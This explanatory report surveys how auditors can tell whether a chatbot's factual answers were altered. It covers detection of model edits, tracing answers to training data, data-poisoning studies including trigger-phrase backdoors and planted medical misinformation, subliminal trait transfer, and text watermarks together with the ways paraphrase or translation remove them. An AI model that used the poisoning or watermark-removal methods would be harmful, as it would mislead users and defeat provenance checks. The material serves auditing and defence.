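Most of the evidence on detecting edits comes from models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, some of them several years old. Edits were generally harder to detect or reverse in the newer models. Reversing a ROME edit worked in 94.5% of cases in GPT-2 XL but 62.9% in Qwen 2.5, and the signs that identified the edited layer in the GPT models were absent in Llama 3. Larger model size seems to help whoever plants a fact through training documents, since Slocum and colleagues found that the planted beliefs were at least as deeply embedded in larger models as in smaller ones.

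The detection experiments were also much easier than a blind audit, in which the auditor would not know whether anyone had planted a fact. The researchers knew the editing method, usually knew which layers it had changed, and had hundreds of examples to train on. They tested mostly on edits that had worked. An auditor who didn't know the method would have to try several detectors, each with its own false alarms, and even if none of them found anything, the model could still contain planted facts.

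Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a closed model. The detector based on probabilities is the closest to being usable, but it needs far more probabilities than providers return. A provider, or an auditor with white-box access, could run the full set. The tests would be most useful against an intruder or a dishonest employee with brief access to the weights, because ROME needs only one example of the new fact and little computing power. But they would be less useful against the provider itself, which could plant a fact by adding documents to a regular training run or a line to the system prompt.

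The methods are better suited to open models that people modify and share. Users can check downloaded weights for the kind of unwanted edit that Holmov and colleagues want to defend against, since the original is often available and users control the copy they run. Users of a hosted chatbot can't do the same, even when its provider names an open model, because they don't know whether the server is running the weights they examined.

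## Tracing what a model says to its training data

An auditor who finds that a model now credits Doss with the Kessel Bridge can try to trace the answer to documents in the training data. The auditor can search the training corpus for the words of the answer, or estimate how the answer would have differed if the developer had left a document out. Both methods cover only what the model learned in training. The training data may contain no trace of an answer that came from a system prompt or from a propaganda site that the chatbot found by searching the web.

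### Searching the corpus for the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a search tool for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest model, with 32 billion weights, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) for exact copies of passages in the model's response.

Scanning the whole corpus for each response would take far too long, so the researchers built a suffix array in advance. This index lists every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. If a response contains "designed by Doss in the style of", the tool finds where this text would fall in the list. The passage that shares the longest opening with it must be next to that place, because sorting puts passages that begin alike together. One lookup therefore finds the longest match from one starting word,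 and the tool runs the lookups for all starting words in parallel.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the longest matching spans, and drop any that lie inside a longer match or run across a sentence boundary.
2. Multiply the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each span, and keep the spans with the lowest products. This favours long spans with rare words. The tool keeps about one span for every 20 tokens of the response.
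3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine score that counts the words a document shares with the conversation and gives rare words more weight.

The first three steps took 4.46 seconds per response on 98 real conversations, whose responses averaged 458 tokens. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open the matching documents and usually find the address of the original web page. An auditor with searchable corpora for two successive models could also search for documents crediting Doss that appear only in the newer corpus.

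However, exact matching misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with changed variable names. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15, because every changed name breaks the match. A document stating that Doss "drew up the plans for the crossing at Kessel" would likewise share few exact phrases with the model's answer.

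A claim can also be split across two matches. In an example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a response about the singer Celine Dion matches the corpus in pieces, one ending with "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and the next starting with "Charlemagne, Quebec". Neither match contains the statement that she was born in Charlemagne, so an auditor would have to read the documents to see whether they support it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found something similar when tracing OLMo's moral judgments. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Part of the gap exists because decisions are short, but the decision is the part an auditor most wants to trace.

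A search by meaning can find paraphrases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with an 808-gigabyte index that stores a vector for each passage of its pretraining data. But "Marent designed the Kessel Bridge" and "Doss designed the Kessel Bridge" would probably have similar vectors, so the auditor would still have to sort the results by claim.

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents their tool retrieves are neither causes of the output nor evidence that it is true.

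### Estimating what a document changed

The direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to train the model again without it and ask the same question. Nobody can afford to do this for each of several billion documents. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, approximate the result with a single trained model:

$$\mathcal I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

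Here $z$ is a training document, $q$ is the question together with the answer under study, and $L$ is the loss, the negative log probability that the model gives to a text. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the loss on the document would change if each weight increased slightly. If the document and the answer have similar gradients, training on the document also made the answer more likely. The Hessian matrix $H$ measures how quickly the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The score divided by the number of training documents estimates how much higher the answer's loss would have been without the document.

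Take a toy model with a single weight, the log odds of "Marent" against "Doss". It trains on 100 documents, of which 90 credit Marent and 10 credit Doss, and so learns to give Doss a probability of 0.10. The gradient is 0.9 for a document that credits Doss and −0.1 for one that credits Marent, and $H$ is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For the answer "Doss", the formula gives:

| Document removed | Estimated change in loss | Change after retraining |
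|---|---|---|
| One that credits Doss | 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.09 / 100 = 0.090 | 0.095 |
| One that credits Marent | 0.9 × (−0.1) / 0.09 / 100 = −0.010 | −0.010 |

The estimates are good for single documents but not for all ten Doss documents together. Their scores add up to a rise of 0.9, which would leave Doss with a probability of about 4%, but a model that never saw those documents would give Doss no probability.

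Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train that long. The effect of removing one document also depends on chance events in training, such as the order of the data. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits affect models' values, therefore repeated its influence estimates with five random orders.

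The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so all large-scale methods replace it with something smaller. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied their method, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion weights and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. They compressed the gradient of each of 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers, but the resulting index still took up 87 terabytes. OLMo's corpus is about 29 times as large, so the same kind of index would need roughly 2,500 terabytes.

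Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduced the storage by approximating each compressed gradient matrix with two short lists of numbers. For an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, this cut the index from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and the time for 1,000 queries from 13 minutes to 36 seconds, but was slightly less accurate than an older method, LoGRA. They also indexed 3.8 million examples for Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, and answered 1,000 queries in 14 minutes.

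These large tests covered only fine-tuning data, whereas models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The estimates were also only modestly accurate. In a small task with 1,024 training examples, Li and colleagues removed single examples, retrained the model, and compared the measured effects with the estimated ones. The average correlation was 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

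### A document that states a fact may not be its cause

A document that never mentions the bridge can have had a much larger effect on the model than one that states that Doss designed it. Chang and colleagues measured the difference between stating a fact and influencing the model, using 5,415 factual questions. For each question, they retrieved ten passages from the training data with TrackStar and ten with each of two ordinary search methods. A separate model checked whether any of the passages stated the fact. The researchers then trained the finished language model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

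| Method | Questions with a top-ten passage that states the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Ordinary search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages had more influence on the model. Many of those passages seem to have taught the model associations it could use to guess the answer. The model correctly answered that the Ethiopian Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. For a question about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

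The extra training step may understate the role of passages that state the fact. If the model learned a passage thoroughly the first time, training on it again will change the model little, even if that passage was the original source.

Wrong answers are closer to what an auditor would investigate. The model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and TrackStar found a passage stating the model's answer for only 28.5% of these. Many of the answers it found stated were defensible, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. The auditor would therefore have no false document to point to for most errors. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models became larger and trained for longer, so results for today's much larger models could be better.

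Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence estimates against retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, tested which facts it got right, and removed every sentence that named both halves of such a fact, for example both Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one half, unless that name was very common. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text. The first model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia mentioned often enough to test right, and the second failed on only 261 of these. It still got the rest right, perhaps because related facts made the answers predictable or because the filter missed some wordings.

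The researchers tested whether influence methods could find the removed sentences for the 261 facts that depended on them. At most 26% of the top ten results named both halves of the fact, and the figure was 35% with another corpus. Most of the rest named only one half, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." An auditor who used such a list to identify the website that changed an answer would often accuse the wrong one.

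### Facts that many documents repeat

Common knowledge is especially hard to trace because so many documents repeat it. In the toy model, removing one of the 90 documents that credit Marent raises the loss on the answer "Marent" by only 0.001, so no single document can usefully be called the cause.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how much repeating a fact across training documents affects attribution. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that they knew which documents each fact came from. An influence method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but under 10% of its top 50 results were correct when each fact had 50. A slower method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers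 added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right documents.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the loss. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to a token, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}},\qquad L_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Once the model has learned a fact well, $p$ is close to 1 for the token that states it, so the factor $1-p$ removes nearly all of that token's contribution to the document's score. At $p = 0.99$, only a hundredth is left. The score then depends mostly on the document's other words. The researchers therefore switched to the gradient of $L_{\text{odds}}$ and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, these two changes raised the share of correct results for a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%.

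The improvement carried over to an established set of real facts but was smaller. After the researchers removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy dropped by 46% with both changes and by 30% without them. A larger drop means the method found documents that mattered more.

BM25 did well throughout the tests with invented facts because the names in those facts occurred nowhere else. "Kessel Bridge" is similarly distinctive. An auditor could therefore start with a word search for documents that mention the bridge, which takes little compute, and use influence estimates only to rank the results.

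### What poisoning experiments imply for detection

Poisoning is the deliberate placement of harmful documents in training data. Researchers who poison data in experiments know which documents they planted, so they can check which audits detect them.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical statements in a popular training dataset. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation made up 0.001% of the data, and harmful completions rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so an auditor relying on them would have passed the poisoned model.

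Alber and colleagues then checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9% of the harmful responses. The F1 score of 85.7% implies that roughly a fifth of the flagged responses were harmless. This is a good result for a method that needs neither the weights nor the training data, but the method depends on a trusted, up-to-date database. Such databases exist for medicine but may not exist for more obscure subjects, such as a regional bridge.

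Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger training sets dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents were designed to make a model produce random text after a certain phrase and otherwise write normally. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this and 100 were not, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The experiment did not test whether poisoning can change a fact that a model states.

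It is unclear whether so few documents could change a settled fact. No ordinary document contains the trigger phrase, so the clean data does not contradict the poisoned documents, but documents that credit Doss would have to compete with all those that credit Marent. The synthetic-document fine-tuning described earlier used 40,000 documents. A fact that appears on only a few web pages would presumably be easier to overturn than the boiling point of water.

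Even so, the result shows how little evidence an auditor may have. If each document has 1,000 tokens, 250 documents make up about 0.0000017% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. (Those in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.) Alber and colleagues' share of 0.001% would be 600 times as much text. If the corpus consists of 15 billion 1,000-token documents, an auditor who reads a random million of them has less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250.

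A targeted search avoids this problem. If the planted documents name the Kessel Bridge, a search for that name will find them however large the corpus is. But the auditor has to know which name to search for, so they should first ask the model about a list of facts.

### Data that look harmless to a reader

Reading the documents may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, although the data contained no reference to owls. They passed on broad misbehaviour in a similar way.

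Subliminal learning occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, for example if both are versions of GPT-4.1. Nature Asia, reporting on the 2026 journal version, notes that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees. A preference for owls is also much less specific than the belief that Doss designed a certain bridge. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, it may not occur when a developer trains all the weights.

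Where the effect does occur, neither a word search nor a human reader would find anything suspicious in the data. Influence estimates don't depend on what a text means, so they might flag the number sequences, but the auditor would have no way to see why. A record of which model generated each dataset would help more. The effect requires a shared base model, so the auditor could concentrate on data from models built on the same base as the one under audit.

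### Who can trace an answer

For most commercial chatbots, only the developer can use these methods, because most developers don't publish their corpora. OLMoTrace works for any model, but whoever runs it needs the full training data. Influence estimation also requires the model's weights and enough computing power to process the whole corpus once. Checking the estimates by retraining takes more computing power, about 5,700 GPU hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

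Outsiders can do all of this for fully open models such as OLMo. Its dataset records list the dataset used at each stage of training and its size, from 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text to 1.6 billion tokens of later examples. To trace a changed answer, an auditor would also want to know when the developer collected each document, which model wrote it, if one did, and which versions of the chatbot trained on it.

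With a closed model, an outsider can search public collections of web text that the developer may have used. A match would show that the claim about Doss was available online, but not that the model learned it there. A developer could instead offer a search tool for its corpus without releasing the corpus itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool can expose copyrighted text and personal information, which gives companies a reason to refuse. Outsiders would also have to trust that the index was complete, because a search would return nothing whether a document had been left out of the index or had never existed.

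## Marking and recognising machine-written text

Text also moves in the other direction, from chatbots to the web pages that later models train on and search tools retrieve. If three websites credit Doss with the Kessel Bridge, an auditor will want to know whether three people researched it or one person pasted a chatbot's answer three times. Several companies now watermark their models' text with a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can find. A watermark can show that a passage probably came from one company's models, but not that the passage is true. Watermarks work worst on short factual answers.

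### Green words and red words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced a scheme that many later ones build on. Before the model picks each token, the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It adds a fixed amount, $\delta$, to the score of every green token, and the model then draws a token as usual. The lists change from step to step, so no word is always green. The model therefore uses green tokens more often than someone writing without the key, who uses them about as often as expected by chance.

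A detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens, and calculates how far the count exceeds chance. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula:

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $G$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a passage of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. An unmarked passage would contain about 100 by chance, so $z$ is 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.24. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in 90,000 unmarked passages scores this high. That is convincing evidence for a single passage, but a company that screened a billion human-written passages would still wrongly flag about 11,000 of them. An auditor who tests thousands of facts at once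 gets false alarms for the same reason.

In the example, a $\delta$ of about 0.62 is enough to raise the green share from 50% to 65%, if the model's probability is evenly split between green and red tokens at each step. But factual text rarely leaves the model so much choice. Suppose only 40 of the 200 tokens could reasonably have been different and the rest were practically certain. The expected number of green tokens is then 106, which gives a $z$ of 0.85, and about one unmarked passage in five would score at least that high. The text would have to be 25 times as long to reach a $z$ of 4.24.

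A stronger mark would be easier to detect but could change the facts in the text. If the model gives the correct answer, Marent, a probability of 0.90 and Doss 0.10, and only Doss is green, a $\delta$ of 0.62 raises the probability of Doss to 0.17. *CORE-BREW* (2026) warns that forcing a fixed rate of favoured tokens into text that allows little choice of words may harm factual accuracy as well as style. Translation also allows little choice. In *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026), one method for marking translations achieved nearly perfect detection but lowered translation quality by about six points on a standard measure.

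### Tournaments between candidate words

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and alters only how the software draws tokens from them.

The software uses the key and the last four tokens to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. It then draws candidates from the model's usual probabilities, eight for a tournament of three rounds, and pairs them up. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates, but the software can calculate the outcome without drawing them. To check a text, the detector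 averages the scores of its tokens over all rounds. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

One round is enough to show how this works in the bridge example, with two candidates drawn at 90% for Marent and 10% for Doss:

| Score of "Marent" | Score of "Doss" | Chance that the model writes "Doss" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 1% (both candidates must be Doss) |
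| 0 | 1 | 19% (at least one candidate must be Doss) |

All four cases are equally likely, and their average is 10%, the model's original probability. SynthID-Text is non-distortionary in this sense. A second configuration, with more than two candidates per match, leaves a stronger mark but lacks this guarantee.

Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on live Gemini traffic, comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over nearly 20 million responses, and found no significant difference between marked and unmarked text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google ran this test itself and published only aggregate results, but their own results were consistent with Google's. They generated answers to 500 open-ended questions with two open models, with and without the watermark, and it altered the prose no more than a new random seed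 did. Neither test checked whether the watermark changes facts. User ratings would be a poor guide to factual changes, because someone who asks who designed a bridge can't easily tell if the answer is wrong.

### Who marks text in 2026

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models, and OpenAI announced a method called textGrain on October 5. According to ASCII.jp's *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか？* (2026), textGrain uses a key to sort candidate tokens into groups and to choose among several sets of group probabilities, each favouring different groups. The sets average out to the model's original probabilities. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that an explicit budget limits how much of the model's randomness the mark can use, which helps preserve variety but makes the mark harder to find.

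| Company | Where the mark is on | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's website, app and API | Nobody through a public tool; Google's public detector covers images, video and audio |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere only if an API customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

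These arrangements leave large gaps. A ChatGPT answer in Japan has no mark by default. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* notes that hundreds of freely available open models don't mark their text either. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists ways even Claude's text can lack a detectable mark, including unusual sampling settings on one model. The absence of a mark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote a passage.

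### How often detectors find the mark

The table shows how often detectors recognised marked English text when researchers set them to flag about 1% of unmarked passages. The SynthID-Text figures come from Nemecek and colleagues, and the textGrain figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

| Text | Share of marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| SynthID-Text on open models, 200 tokens | 39% |
| SynthID-Text on open models, 400 tokens | 56–59% |
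| textGrain, 200 tokens on psychology | about 80% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens on psychology | about 95% |
| textGrain in an editing test, before any edits | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% replaced | 17% |

The results don't show that textGrain is better than SynthID-Text, because the models, prompts and detectors differed. Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest SynthID-Text detector, which averages the scores, although the public software also includes a trained one. A 1% false positive rate is far too high for screening the web, since it would flag ten million of every billion human-written passages.

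Results on computer code suggest that watermarks will be hard to detect in short factual answers. Nemecek and colleagues' detector had an area under the curve of 0.55 to 0.57 on code, where guessing gives 0.5. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Code is often short and leaves little choice of token, and the same is true of a one-sentence answer about a bridge. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* reports that as few as 20 words can in theory be enough to identify machine-written text. This holds only for favourable combinations of words, and "Ilse Marent designed the Kessel Bridge" is unlikely to be one of them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word is right after "Principia", so the watermark cannot influence the choice.

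Swapping in a synonym damages a watermark beyond the swapped word, because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. With a four-token context, as in SynthID-Text, a token keeps its original score only if it and the four tokens before it are unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of tokens at random, about 59% of tokens keep their scores. If the editor replaces 25%, about 24% do.

Translation does even more damage to a watermark, because it replaces every token. OpenAI says translation reliably removes its textGrain mark, according to Lupa.cz. Even without editing, the detection rate in European languages other than English is only 42% to 69%. If someone uses Claude to translate a ChatGPT answer, the new text can lose OpenAI's mark and will carry Anthropic's, because Claude generated every word.

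The evidence on whether watermarks survive paraphrase is mixed. *On the Reliability of Watermarks* found that people who thoroughly reworded marked text still left fragments of the original, so a detector with a very strict threshold could find a green-list mark after 800 tokens on average. Few factual answers are that long. Many tests also measure how often the detector flags paraphrased marked text but not how often it flags paraphrased human text. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) cautions that rewording may shift the scores of unmarked text too, in which case the stated false positive rate no longer applies.

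### Why no mark can survive every attack

In theory, an attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the text if they can judge whether one version is as good as another and can make small random changes that often preserve quality. The attacker changes a phrase, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats this until the wording depends very little on the original. Most good answers must be unmarked, or the detector would constantly flag human writers, so the attacker will probably end up with an unmarked one.

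The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme. But the argument fails if nobody can easily judge quality, or if small changes can't turn one good answer into very different good ones. Both assumptions seem reasonable for ordinary prose, since a second language model can judge quality and make the changes. Nemecek and colleagues add that the result does not make marks easy to remove in practice. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) accept the impossibility result and propose that providers certify how well a detector works under stated conditions, without claiming that it withstands every attack.

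### Testing for a mark without the key

Without the key, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model watermarks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, whose text Anthropic says it watermarks. The test asks the model to copy a sentence ending in a string of digits and add one of four words. If a watermark is present, the digits just before the choice should favour certain words, however the sentence starts. None of ten versions of the test detected a watermark. Experiments on an open model showed one possible reason. SynthID-Text doesn't apply its watermark when the same few tokens recur, so if the software counts tokens in the user's prompt as already seen, copying the digits turns the watermark off at the point being tested.

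Desyatirikov then asked the model to copy a forty-digit number without the spaces between its digits, followed by plums, limes, dates or kiwis. The nine numbers differed only in their last digit. With Fable, the average share of one fruit varied by 57 percentage points between numbers. In two Claude models that Anthropic did not yet list as marked, it varied by 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. In an unmarked Qwen model, the share later varied by 59 points, so a large variation alone doesn't prove that a mark is present.

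A before-and-after comparison of Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also listed as marked by November 8, was more informative. The same prompts under the same model name now gave a variation of 47 points instead of 12, with no refusals. The pattern across digits closely resembled Fable's, as it would if the two models shared a key. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also listed as marked by then, showed no such pattern. New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) gives November 16 as the date the mark was extended to Haiku 4.5, so the model may not have carried it when Desyatirikov ran the test.

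### Signed files, stored answers and style detectors

Signed metadata is more reliable than a watermark as long as it stays attached. C2PA is an open standard for metadata that records where a file came from, with a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered the record. Camera manufacturers use it, and Anthropic adds this metadata to supported image files that Claude produces. Taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can remove the metadata. Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry it, so C2PA gives little help with chatbot answers.

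A provider can also store everything its models write and search the record for a submitted passage. Dathathri and colleagues note that this takes a lot of coordination and raises privacy concerns, because the company has to keep all conversations. A short statement of fact would also match many human texts. But unlike the other methods here, stored answers show an auditor of common knowledge what the chatbot said before the audit began.

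Detectors that don't rely on a watermark look for statistical or stylistic signs of machine writing. They can in principle work on any model's text, but their record is poor. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. New University cites a 2023 Stanford study in which such detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written. Nemecek and colleagues explain that these tools tend to flag predictable text, and that a limited vocabulary makes text look predictable. The detectors may well flag plain factual prose for the same reason.

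### Estimating the machine-written share of a collection

A detector too unreliable to judge single passages can still measure how much of a large collection is machine-written, because its error rates are predictable over many passages. Suppose a detector flags a share $s$ of machine-written passages and a share $e$ of human ones. If $\pi$ is the unknown machine-written share, the detector will flag a share

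$$f=\pi s+(1-\pi)e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{f-e}{s-e}$$

In the SynthID-Text experiment, the detection rate was 39% and the false positive rate was 1%. If a detector with these rates flags 8,600 of 100,000 passages, the formula estimates that 20% are machine-written, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point. But at that share, the detector has missed 12,200 of the 20,000 machine-written passages, and 800 of the passages it flagged were written by humans.

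The sampling error is small, but assuming the wrong detection rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If people had edited the marked passages so much that the detector caught only 20% of them, the same 8,600 flags would mean a share of 40%. The estimate also covers only text from the company whose watermark key the detector uses.

Another method uses words that became suddenly more common after chatbots appeared. If a word occurred in 2% of scientific abstracts before then and occurs in 5% now, models must have affected at least 3.1% of abstracts, provided that people's own use of the word has stayed the same:

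$$\pi\ge\frac{p_{\text{now}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

This estimate is a minimum because it assumes every machine-written abstract contains the word. If experiments show that only 17% do, the estimate rises to 20%. People who read a lot of machine-written text may start to use the words common in it, which would make the estimate too high. The method also can't separate abstracts that a model wrote from those it only polished.

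Lupa.cz considers watermarks more useful for this kind of measurement, and for spotting mass campaigns that publish unedited text, than for judging a single document. An auditor could use them to check whether a growing share of web pages about a subject comes from chatbots. If so, agreement among those pages would be weaker evidence that their claims are true.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers since August 2, 2026 to mark generated content, including text, in a form that machines can detect. Systems on the market before that date have until December 2. Delbianco and colleagues note that the law allows for technical feasibility, cost, the limits of each type of content and the state of the art. A provider could therefore argue that a six-word answer is too short to mark. According to ASCII.jp, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual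 revenue, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories combine several methods, including signed metadata. Nemecek and colleagues object that the code commits companies to providing detectors but sets no common test for them, so outsiders can't verify how well the deployed marks work.

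The law also requires whoever publishes machine-written text on matters of public interest to give it a clear, visible label, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises that these matters include public health and consumer safety, but don't automatically include marketing or private messages to clients. An article about the Kessel Bridge might not count as a matter of public interest.

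China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. They require visible notices in many services and hidden labels in file metadata. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to August 2, 2026.

### The same mark on a right and a wrong answer

None of these laws requires marked text to be accurate, and the mark looks the same whether Claude credits Marent or Doss. The mark also doesn't show that the claim came from a model. If a historian writes an article about Marent and Claude translates it, the translation carries the mark although every fact comes from the historian. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar concern about press releases that people draft themselves and have Claude tidy up. Anthropic replies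 that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words for a reliable signal.

Today's marks don't record which version of a model wrote the text either. A watermark could carry a short message such as a version number, which would help an auditor date a saved answer. But the published SynthID-Text scheme carries no message, and such messages often don't survive editing. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), no tested scheme recovered the full message from more than 6.8% of edited texts, and the individual bits recovered after paraphrasing were close to random.

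A watermark can disturb an audit. The table for SynthID-Text showed that one round can move the chance of "Doss" from 10% to 1% or 19%, depending on the key and the preceding four tokens. Over 30 rounds these shifts add up, and in most contexts one name wins almost every time. With a fixed key, Marent would win in nearly nine out of ten contexts and Doss in nearly one out of ten. The average chance of "Doss" over many contexts stays at 10%, but the chatbot may give the wrong name to almost everyone whose answer begins "The Kessel Bridge was designed by". A new key could reverse this overnight without any change to the weights.

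This follows from the published method, but nobody has shown that it happens in a commercial chatbot. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the mark where only one answer is right. The software can't look up the right answer, though, so it has to rely on the model's probabilities, and a split of 90% to 10% still leaves a choice. A provider could switch the mark off for such tokens, but Nemecek and colleagues found no provider that discloses whether it does.

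An auditor can reduce the problem by asking for each fact in several ways that lead to differently worded answers. Setting the temperature to zero also avoids it, because the model then makes no random choices for the watermark to influence. If one wording suddenly produces Doss every time while the others still produce Marent, the auditor should check whether the provider has recently introduced a watermark before suspecting that someone has changed the fact.

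## Repeated audits of what chatbots tell people

To find out which facts a chatbot gives its users, someone has to question it repeatedly and compare the answers. Watermarks and alarms about changed endpoints don't reveal those facts. Researchers and fact-checkers who have done this mostly asked about elections, wars and viral rumours, rather than settled facts such as who designed a bridge. Their audits still show what repeated questioning can detect, and how easily a change in the audit can be mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

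### Twelve models, almost every day

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, sent more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example on its own, with "I am a Democrat" in front, or with a request for a concise answer. Eight of the models had no internet access. One, from Perplexity, searched the web itself, and the other three were Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models that the team connected to Google Search. The project cost about $33,500, or roughly $300 a day, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

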